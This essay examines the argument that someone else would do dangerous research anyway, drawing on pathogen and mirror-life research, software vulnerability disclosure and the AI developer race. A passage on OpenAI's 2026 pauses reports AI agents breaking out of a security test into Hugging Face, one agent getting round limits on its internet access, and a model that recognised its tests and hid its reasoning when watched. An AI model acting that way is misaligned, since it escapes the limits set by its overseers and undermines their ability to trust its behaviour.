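Gregory Lewis, a public health doctor, asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2018) whether the horsepox research was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic team decides for everyone. If so, the fact that others could have done the work is evidence against doing it rather than a justification, since they had the chance and didn't take it. But some of them may have lacked money or interest, in which case their inaction is weak evidence of what they thought of the risk.

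Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis et al., 2019) recommends that scientists look for such hazards before starting work, ask how much the information would help well-meaning people and how much it would help hostile ones, and choose the way of disclosing it that most favours the well-meaning. A scientist who says only that the information would have come out anyway has not made that comparison or considered how to disclose the information.

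### What a hostile group gained

A result that is obvious to experts may not be obvious to a hostile group. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attempt would cost a group $1 million and would succeed if the result is possible at all. If the group thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it is possible, its expected cost per success is $2.5 million. A published demonstration that raises its confidence to 95 per cent lowers this to about $1.05 million. If the group was already 90 per cent sure, the expected cost falls only from $1.11 million to $1.05 million.

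Evans was in effect claiming that experts already knew horsepox could be synthesized, and for a well-informed poxvirus expert in 2016 that was probably true. It was less true of bird flu in 2011, when virologists were divided over whether the virus could become transmissible between mammals. A group with little expertise might have been unsure in both cases, and such a group gains most from knowing that somebody has succeeded. A demonstration may also save it from trying approaches that don't work. However, neither paper supplied the skill, equipment or secrecy that a weapon would need, and no known attack has drawn on either.

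The time gained is harder to estimate. If a paper is withheld, a group that only copies published work has to wait until another scientist publishes something similar. With bird flu, that took about a year, and it could have taken longer if journals and funders had treated the next paper the same way. With horsepox, falling DNA prices would probably have led somebody to build a poxvirus within several years. These are rough guesses about legitimate scientists, whom a funder or an ethics committee can still influence.

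Whether those years would have helped depends on what governments would have done with them. The obvious defence against someone recreating smallpox is to make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders and customers. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that in June 2026, nearly nine years after the horsepox news, technology executives and scientists including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed an open letter asking lawmakers to make such checks compulsory. They warned that AI could supply knowledge whose absence had kept people who wanted biological weapons from getting them. So Evans's warning did not bring about the main precaution it called for, but the record also suggests that governments would have wasted much of a delay.

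### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria mostly work by recognising shapes, so they might fail against it, and it could spread through people, crops and wild animals with little to stop it.

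In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that "research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria not be permitted" and that funders announce that they would not support it (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). They left open the possibility that compelling new evidence would show mirror life to be safe. They also wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these may make longer-lasting drugs.

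Several of the signatories had seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis, set out in a 299-page report, changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had been working on a mirror cell, could have argued that someone else would build one, but she changed course in 2023 after studying the risks, according to Common Dreams.

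Stopping was easier for her than for Joliot or Fouchier, partly because the goal was at least ten years away and nobody had a finished result to lose. Few groups could attempt it, and many of the people best placed to try signed the same paper. It also offered little reward. The WHO (2026) sees few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and ambition. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts raised the alarm and gave their owners a strategic advantage.

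Mirror bacteria also don't fit either of the games described earlier, in which a laboratory gained something by proceeding alone. A country that accepted the warnings would gain nothing by building an organism that might kill its own people and crops, and if a rival built one first, building a second would not protect it. This weakens the usual reason for racing. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) accordingly advise the United States to commit itself not to develop mirror life "even if other actors are suspected of pursuing it." Truman's advisers in 1950 took the opposite view of the hydrogen bomb because they believed an American bomb would offset a Soviet one.

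The remaining danger comes from people who don't accept the warnings, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse. Kalra and colleagues think someone might go ahead because they reject the scientific concerns, believe they can control the risks, or imagine they could make a weapon and control whom it harms. *Mirror life: addressing a potential biothreat*, an article by supporters of the ban in Think Global Health, accepts that self-restraint by scientists is not enough and calls for lasting policy.

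The warning was an information hazard, because it told everyone that mirror bacteria might be terribly destructive. The scientists apparently judged that it would help defenders more than attackers, since the obstacles are large enough to stop a hostile group from acting on it for years. Kalra and colleagues also think that secrecy would not work, because scientists in many countries have the materials and skills, and that it would make rivals suspicious.

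Since then the discussion has moved to governments and international bodies. Nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists and policymakers met in Paris in June 2025, according to The Debrief. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for international guardrails well before anyone can build such an organism. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, from the Kazakh news site KZ24, reports a conference in Singapore on 28 September 2026. Ireland (2026), in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, reported that no group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism, although the EU, the United States and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019.

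Not everyone finds the danger so clear. Advisers to the UK government said that creating mirror life would be extremely difficult, if it is possible at all. At a panel held by GESDA, a Geneva science foundation, Gérard Escher argued for narrow red lines instead of sweeping rules, at a time when public stories were running ahead of the science (*Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026). Scientists also disagree about where to draw the line. Some would draw it at a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, because building one would remove a major obstacle to mirror life. Others want mirror ribosomes for making drugs. Scientists have given up little by holding back so far, and restraint will be much harder when a step towards mirror life is also useful.

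### The rules in late 2026

President Trump ordered an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function" research in May 2025. Officials missed that year's deadline for a replacement policy, and Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The White House released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 28 July 2026.

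The US government's policy bans federal money for research that is meant or likely to produce any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. These outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, changing which species it infects, and recreating one that is extinct or eradicated. A footnote adds mirror organisms. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longtime critic of such work, concludes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

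Projects that only might produce one of these outcomes need approval through a single independent review body, which the government must set up by mid-October. Agencies have until mid-November to issue detailed guidance. Until then, projects that the NIH suspended in 2025 stay suspended (Cobb 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The NIH is also consulting until 19 October on a draft biosafety policy to replace the guidelines that grew out of the Asilomar meeting (NIH 2026, *Request for Comment*).

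The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban on federal support for gain-of-function research could weaken the response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued in the *Baltimore Sun* that the country needs such research to fight future pandemics. In *Headwinds and harm* (2026), Wain-Hobson challenged them to name one case in which making a pathogen more dangerous had helped to develop a test, drug or vaccine. Much of the ban's effect depends on which research officials include, and RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria for the banned category.

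The United States adopted its policy without waiting for other countries to agree. The policy also cuts off American funding for life-science research in "countries of concern" and encourages everyone else to stop the most dangerous work. This may be enough where American grants fund the lab likely to do the work instead, as they did in Rotterdam. Elsewhere, there is little to stop another lab from doing it. The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons but has no inspectors, and the WHO's 2022 framework for governing risky biology is voluntary.

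The policy also leaves a gap within the United States for privately funded work. It acknowledges that stopping such work would take new legislation, and institutions that receive no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow it. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, reached the full Senate in September 2025. Evans built horsepox at a Canadian university with a private company's money, so a funding ban like the policy's would probably not have stopped him.

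## Software flaws and the claim that attackers already know

David Evans said the danger his horsepox work revealed had always been there. An 1853 treatise on locks made a similar defence of Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American locksmith who had picked two of the most trusted locks in Britain during the Great Exhibition in London in 1851. Some people thought he should have kept his methods to himself. The treatise, based on his papers, replied that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them", so publicity mainly helped honest people, who would learn which locks to replace.

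Hobbs could only guess how much rogues knew. Software researchers have tried to measure how often a second person finds the same flaw, and their figures can help test the replacement claim.

### Full disclosure and deadlines

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider misuse software, for instance to read private files or take control of a computer. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Software makers correct vulnerabilities by issuing patches, which protect only the people who install them. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch yet, and its name refers to the number of days the maker has known about it.

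A researcher who found a flaw once had little choice but to tell the maker and wait. In the 1990s, researchers who were tired of waiting began to publish flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with instructions for exploiting them. This practice is called full disclosure. Supporters argued that users could then protect themselves and that makers would fix flaws faster. Critics argued that it helped attackers before anyone had a fix. In 2001 Scott Culp of Microsoft called it "information anarchy" and complained that the people who wrote that year's computer worms had used material that security researchers had published.

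Most of the field settled on a compromise now known as coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the software's maker first and publishes when a patch is ready or a deadline passes. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) describes the policy of CERT/CC, an American centre that mediates between researchers and makers, which allowed 45 days before publication, with extensions for difficult cases. Ozment also cites a study by Arora and colleagues, who found that immediate publication made companies more likely to patch, and to patch faster, but increased the number of attacks.

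### Why the rediscovery rate matters

Both camps assumed that attackers would soon find the same flaws. If that is rarely true, publishing a flaw tells attackers something they would not otherwise have known, and a spy agency can keep one for its own use with little risk to the public. If it is usually true, silence leaves users exposed to people who already have the flaw or soon will. American officials weigh these risks in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which decides whether the government reports a flaw or keeps it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to report one.

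The computer scientist Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, set the choice out as a formula. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows. If she reports it, the maker issues a patch, but the patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they attack everyone who has not installed it. Call the cost of those attacks A. If she says nothing and nobody else finds the flaw, the cost is zero. If she says nothing and an attacker finds it, there is a period of secret attacks, costing S, and then the flaw becomes public and the cost A follows anyway. With p as the chance that an attacker finds it, reporting is better only if

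p × (S + A) > A.

If the secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, p must be above 80 per cent, but if they do four times as much, it need only be above 20 per cent.

To estimate p, Rescorla used ICAT, an American government index of published flaws. He reasoned that if researchers were using up the stock of flaws in a program, they would find fewer as it aged. He found no reliable decline in four operating systems, which suggested that the stock was almost unlimited and that two people searching it at random would hardly ever find the same flaw. When he pooled 1,391 flaws in a way that he knew exaggerated the decline, half were found within about two and a half years, or roughly a quarter of the remaining flaws each year. His data therefore allowed anything from almost no rediscovery to a good deal of it.

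Rescorla also thought that publishing flaws might do harm even if attackers would eventually find them all, because most people would rather suffer an attack later than now. If society discounts future losses by 3 per cent a year, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker is at least 12 per cent worse than discovery by a researcher. If the discount rate is 12 per cent, it has to be at least 52 per cent worse. He doubted that the difference was that large, partly because he had seen an estimate that secret flaws leak out after about a month.

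The most doubtful assumption is that people search at random. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that, in his experience, people trained in the same field tend to think alike and so find the same flaws. Rescorla (2004) replied that how often this happens was an open question that needed more study.

### What the studies found

Ozment tested Rescorla's assumption on Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which credited the people who had reported each flaw. Of the 182 flaws with a credited finder, 14 (7.7 per cent) had two or three independent finders. He checked that they were independent by reading their announcements or writing to them. The count is probably too low, because Microsoft may not have credited everybody and because a second finder could be counted only until the patch came out, usually within three months. The rate for a full year would therefore be higher.

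In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, the RAND researchers Ablon and Bogart (2017) used much rarer data, on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, which they got from a private exploit developer they call BUSBY. In the median year, other people found and disclosed 5.76 per cent of the group's stock. For 90-day periods, the median was 0.87 per cent. Over the 14 years, others found and disclosed about 40 per cent. Exploits survived for 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half.

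The yearly rate and the average lifetime don't fit together well. If others find exploits at a steady rate and the exploits last 6.9 years on average, that rate must be about 13 per cent a year, more than twice the 5.76 per cent figure. The two figures probably differ because they describe different sets of exploits. The lifetime comes from 127 exploits that had a known starting date and were either still secret or publicly disclosed. The yearly figure is a median over a larger stock, which also included exploits disabled by a change in the code and others whose status was unknown. People usually quote the 5.76 per cent, but the lifetimes suggest that it may be too low for flaws that still work.

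In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted duplicate reports of serious flaws in the public records of four software projects. They counted a rediscovery only when two different parties had reported the same flaw.

| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, a web browser | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox, a web browser | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android, a phone operating system | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
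| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

In their first version, Herr and colleagues put the rate higher, at 15 to 20 per cent a year according to CyberScoop. That range may be the source of the often-repeated figure of 20 per cent. They revised the rate down after discovering that some of Chrome's duplicates came from Google's own automatic testing system reporting the same flaw twice.

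Other errors make the count too low. Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish company independently found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so the data omit even this famous rediscovery.

### Why the figures differ

The two 2017 studies differ mainly in who was searching for flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build exploits for private buyers look for different flaws from people who report them, and use different methods. Many of the publicly reported flaws in Chrome were found by fuzzing, in which a program feeds software random input until it fails. Two people who fuzz the same browser will often find the same flaw, but an exploit developer who reads the code by hand may find one that no fuzzer reaches.

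The studies also covered different periods. Herr and colleagues could see duplicates only between the first report and the patch, since hardly anyone reports a flaw that has already been fixed. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries they saw came within a month. Ablon and Bogart followed flaws for years, but much of their stock at any time was old, and a flaw that has stayed hidden for five years is probably harder to find than one reported last week. If anything, the difference in periods makes the gap between the studies' rediscovery rates look smaller than it is. Within a month of the first report, 6.9 per cent of Chrome's flaws and 13.9 per cent of Android's had a second finder, while the private stock typically lost less than 1 per cent in three months.

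Neither study measures what attackers know. Criminals don't file bug reports, and Flashpoint, a security company, noted that RAND probably knew when the second finder had reported a flaw but not when they had found it. Exploit sellers also disagree about how long zero-days last. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, an executive at Exodus, which sells zero-days, said their average shelf life was closer to one year. His customers may want exploits for the products most heavily searched for flaws, such as browsers, or he may be counting exploits that stopped working for other reasons.

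### A hundred hidden flaws

Suppose an intelligence agency keeps 100 flaws secret, and other people find a fixed share of the remaining ones each year. The table shows how many they have found in total at RAND's rate of about 6 per cent a year, at the 13 per cent implied by RAND's figures for flaw lifetimes, and at the commonly cited 20 per cent.

| Share found each year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
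|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6 | 12 | 17 |
| 13% | 13 | 24 | 34 |
| 20% | 20 | 36 | 49 |

At a rediscovery rate of 20 per cent a year, the chance that somebody else would find a given flaw within three years is close to even. At 6 per cent, reaching an even chance would take about 11 years. So even at the highest of these rates, a researcher who publishes a flaw and says that attackers would have found it within three years anyway is more likely to be wrong than right. Naked Security, a news site run by the security company Sophos, described it as a long-held principle that when a good guy discovers a flaw, criminals probably know it already, but none of these studies supports a claim that strong.

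A low rate of rediscovery can justify keeping one flaw and still make it dangerous for an agency to keep a hundred. In the same table, other people find between 17 and 49 of the agency's flaws within three years, and each flaw may affect millions of computers. If half of those finders are attackers, they get between 8 and 24 flaws, while honest finders report the rest and the makers patch them. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, therefore ties the value of a report to the chance that an attacker would have used the flaw before another honest finder reported it.

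Secrets can also be stolen, and rediscovery rates don't count theft. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm locked computers around the world using a flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept for its own use. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had obtained the agency's tools and published them, so nobody needed to rediscover the flaw. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* treats such attacks as a reminder of the damage unpatched flaws can do. But Microsoft had issued a patch two months before WannaCry, so most of the damage came in the period Rescorla worried about, after the fix was out and before people had installed it.

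### What AI has changed

Ozment's first explanation for why people rediscover flaws was that they use similar tools. AI gives thousands of people nearly the same tool. In the rate model, groups search independently, but people who run the same AI system over the same code are much less independent, so they are more likely to find the same flaws.

The tools became useful quickly. In August 2025, at the final of a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, automated systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and 18 others that were already there. A month earlier, Google had said that its AI system Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, that was known only to attackers, who were about to use it.

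In the spring of 2026, maintainers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, said that different people were now regularly sending them the same flaws, found with AI tools. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, argued that flaws found this way are hardly secret, so there is little point in discussing them on a private list. These are complaints rather than measurements, and the duplicates come from people who report flaws, so they are weak evidence of how often attackers find the same ones. Many AI-written reports are worthless. The maintainer of curl, a tool for transferring data, ended its cash rewards for reports in January 2026 because he was receiving so many bad ones.

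If p is rising, silence is riskier and deadlines should be shorter. But AI also helps attackers read a patch and work out what it fixed, which raises A, the harm from publishing. Attackers were getting faster even before the newest AI models. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time between a patch and the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. These changes have opposite effects in Rescorla's formula, and the balance depends on how quickly users install patches.

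Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, has kept its 90-day deadline but changed what it reveals before then. Since July 2025 it has announced each flaw within a week of reporting it, naming the company and the product but giving no technical details. Companies that build products on the flawed code can then prepare to pass the fix on to their users. The announcement gives attackers little more than a place to look, though that may help someone with a good AI system more than it helped someone searching by hand.

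### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic applied the same reasoning to a tool for finding flaws. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to several dozen organisations that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix their flaws first.

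Anthropic said it expected other developers to have similar models before long. It therefore accepted the replacement claim but drew the opposite of the usual conclusion, that defenders needed as much time as they could get before other developers caught up.

They got very little. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks later, and by the end of April the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had found that it did about as well as Mythos Preview on the institute's cyber tests. OpenAI must have been training GPT-5.5 well before Anthropic's announcement, so the model was a real replacement rather than a reaction. The security company AISLE also reported that small models anyone can download could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had described. But AISLE had shown them the relevant pieces of code, which removed the hardest part, working out where to look.

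GPT-5.5 shortened the head start less than its test scores suggest. OpenAI trained it to refuse many requests that would help attackers, and kept a less restricted version for security professionals whose identity it had checked. Attackers without that access gain most when someone releases a comparable model that anyone can download and alter. That may take several months or more, and this delay matters more for defence than the two weeks or so between the two companies.

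Even several months may not be enough. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said that maintainers had fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws the model had found. People still had to check each report, then write and test a patch, which users then had to install. Herr and colleagues recall that OpenSSL supported as much as two thirds of web traffic in 2014, on what they call a shoestring budget. Even with early notice, a project like that can't fix a thousand flaws before a rival company releases its next model.

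## AI developers

AI developers say they keep building systems they call dangerous because somebody else would take the lead if they held back. They point to cases like Claude Mythos Preview, which OpenAI matched within about two weeks. They have used this argument since before most of the companies existed, and they have helped make it true by acting on it.

### The companies' own case

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent Elon Musk an email that later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. Seven months later he and Musk helped found OpenAI.

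In the email, Altman claimed that AI was inevitable, without saying when it would arrive, and that Google would be a worse developer. He gave no reason to think Google was close, and in 2015 only a handful of organisations were trying to build general AI. A new entrant matters most in a field that small. In the rate model, a second group halves the average wait, while an eleventh shortens it by about 9 per cent.

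The same reasoning then produced more rivals, each of which gave the existing companies another competitor to cite. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted to put more weight on safety, and Musk founded xAI in 2023 as an alternative to OpenAI and Google. Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier.

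OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building general AI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. The replaceability argument would instead justify continuing whoever the rival was. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and it does not appear to have named one.

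Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 but withheld it from the public and used it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Withholding Claude therefore delayed the public arrival of such chatbots by about half a year at most.

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy promised that the company would stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. It was now citing its rivals to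 justify staying in the race, having previously cited them mainly to justify entering it. The new condition resembles a result from Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows.

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes a similar clause that OpenAI added to its safety framework in 2025. The clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI says it would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. If several companies have clauses like these, one reckless release could lead them all to loosen their standards, and each could then truthfully say that the others had done so.

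Amodei gave the newest version of Anthropic's case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei wrote that since a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. He said Anthropic's "Race to the Top" means showing what responsible practice looks like and using market pressure to make rivals copy it, not rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He said that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice.

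If that is right, Anthropic's presence makes its rivals more careful, and the company can defend itself without claiming that its presence makes no difference. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic's presence also pushes others to race towards superintelligence, and that a company can set a good example from second place.

### How far apart the developers are

Anthropic's condition requires someone to judge whether a lead is significant. In the autumn of 2026 the two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, were very close. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one index, gave both 53 points. Claude Opus 5.5 then put Anthropic five points ahead. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI soon followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195*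 that the two models were level on an index from the research group Epoch AI, and that OpenAI's was three points behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

If everyone else continues at the same speed, removing the leader delays the next milestone only by the length of its lead, which here is weeks. That supports steps 1 and 2 for any one of these companies, but not for all the leaders together, because the next developers are further behind. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

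Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and alter them. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models from all countries lagged behind the best models by about three months on average. The gap looked larger in September 2026, when the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 points on the Artificial Analysis index for its best open-weight model and Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, though index points don't convert neatly into months.

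These comparisons cover only models that companies have announced. A developer may have a better unannounced model, so outsiders and rivals can't be sure who leads. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast recorded in September, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. The gaps also understate the effect of a leader's departure if the other developers depend on its ideas, or spend as much as they do only because the leader spends heavily.

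### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Over the next three months OpenAI held work back several times, as the table shows. The August dates are from OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*. Reuters relayed the Wall Street Journal's report about GPT-6.1 Astra.

| 2026 | What OpenAI held back | What its rivals released |
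|---|---|---|
| August | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of that kind, until 28 August | Grok 4.6 from Musk's company; a test model from DeepSeek in China; Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
| Late September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, after an agent got round limits on its internet access | Claude Opus 5.5; Gemini 4 Argon from Google, at first for a restricted group |
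| October to mid-November | GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests | Claude Fable 5.2; two new Google models |

No rival announced that it was stopping because OpenAI had. Anthropic did pause some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, and Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but both companies cited problems of their own.

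This fits the replacement claim but does not test it well. A model that came out in August had been in development for months, so its release is weak evidence of how its developer reacted to OpenAI. OpenAI also did not ask anyone to join the September pause. It tied the end of the pause to its own safeguards and did not offer to extend it if others stopped too.

The episode is better evidence of how much a developer loses by pausing briefly. By mid-November, after several weeks of pauses and a shelved model, OpenAI was level with Anthropic on Epoch's index. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, thought GPT-6.2 Astra was intelligent but worse than before in many practical ways. Outsiders also can't tell how many customers OpenAI lost. Still, Anthropic did not build a lead that OpenAI couldn't close.

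OpenAI could also end its pauses whenever it liked. 80,000 Hours says that Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

### Coxon's resignation and the call to slow down

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic could replace him, so his departure probably did little to slow its work. But Coxon could explain his resignation in public, which Rotblat could not do when he left Los Alamos. The writer Jasmine Sun said on ChinaTalk that Coxon's post had reached people far outside the field, including the singers Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers, who had shared it, and that he was spending time with Senator Bernie Sanders.

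It is hard to say how much of the alarm Coxon caused. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" had come out at the end of July, and details of the Hugging Face attack kept emerging over the summer. Sun thought that public anger about data centres had merged with fears about safety. Mowshowitz noted that Coxon pledged to donate his Anthropic equity in November, the week the company first sold shares to the public. The pledge makes it harder to call him self-interested, but it is not evidence that his forecast is right.

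On 12 September, days after Coxon left, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic adopted the first proposal without waiting for anyone. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised OpenAI would do the same. By November OpenAI had let in evaluators whom Mowshowitz called "somewhat embedded".

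In this case one company moved first and its main rival followed, which is some evidence against step 4, the claim that refusing changes nothing else. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller concession than pausing, and Amodei did not offer to pause alone.

Other leaders have said they would stop if everybody did. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every company and country would join. "I think so," he said, in a clip that Liron Shapira replays in *Special Report*. In March campaigners asked the companies to make that promise formally. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026) that Anthropic had expressed interest but its new policy did not commit to it.

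A developer that offers to slow down only if every other company and country does the same commits itself to little, since a single refusal releases everyone. It can also be unclear whom the offer binds. In July a policy lead at Google DeepMind posted a meme mocking the idea of a coordinated slowdown, and Shapira asked whether Hassabis spoke for his own company. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Being Against Handoverism*, said that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

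### "Against SURA"

Alexander had already argued for a pause that binds everyone. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing an agreement in which America and China inspect each other's data centres, and an opponent keeps replying that America can't stop alone. Alexander complained in the blog's *Open Thread 427* that most real debates had not got past this exchange.

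In the autumn Scott Alexander criticised people who wanted the careful side to stop alone. His LessWrong post "Against SURA" takes its name from "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". His definition, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, covers the "alignment-pilled", meaning those convinced that making AI do what humans want is a serious problem. Under SURA, alignment-pilled companies must stop regardless of what they expect their rivals to do. Such employees should quit, even if they work on safety or think their company better than the others. Such countries should unilaterally ban or heavily restrict AI progress. Alexander complained that the people who say this have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway."

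He would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. His second choice is for the most careful companies to agree on a pause among themselves. If Plan A fails, he wants to keep Plan C available, in which the careful companies build as long a lead as they can, use it to make their AI safe, and release that AI only when less careful rivals are about to overtake them. If the careful companies had already stopped, their less careful rivals would decide how safe the first superintelligence was.

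The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) sided with Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety*. He argued that precautions require money and time, so only companies with a lead and some market power can take them. If the leaders paused, he argued, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, which was hiring software engineers, sponsored the post, and Decker said his views were independent of the company.

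Mowshowitz agreed with what he thought was Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause will probably not happen, so people should care about what comes next. He thought extreme forms of stopping unilaterally could damage Plan C, but expected reasonable ones to help it. He believed that companies pushing AI forward use up time everyone needs, and that people who leave while raising the alarm do change things. He also thought building something that might kill everyone was probably wrong in itself, although he does not usually judge acts by fixed rules.

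Coxon's case gives some support to the claim about leaving, at least for researchers whose work makes AI more capable. It is harder to defend the demand that safety researchers also quit. A company that loses them may develop AI just as fast with fewer people looking for problems, so the publicity from their leaving would have to make up for the lost safety work.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to Plan C itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compared it with a tweet by an American entrepreneur who openly wanted his own side to dominate. He wrote that the two plans differed in tone but both held that powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should get there first. He asked people to follow rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them. A rule that lets the good side race lets everyone race, because every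 side can believe it is the good one.

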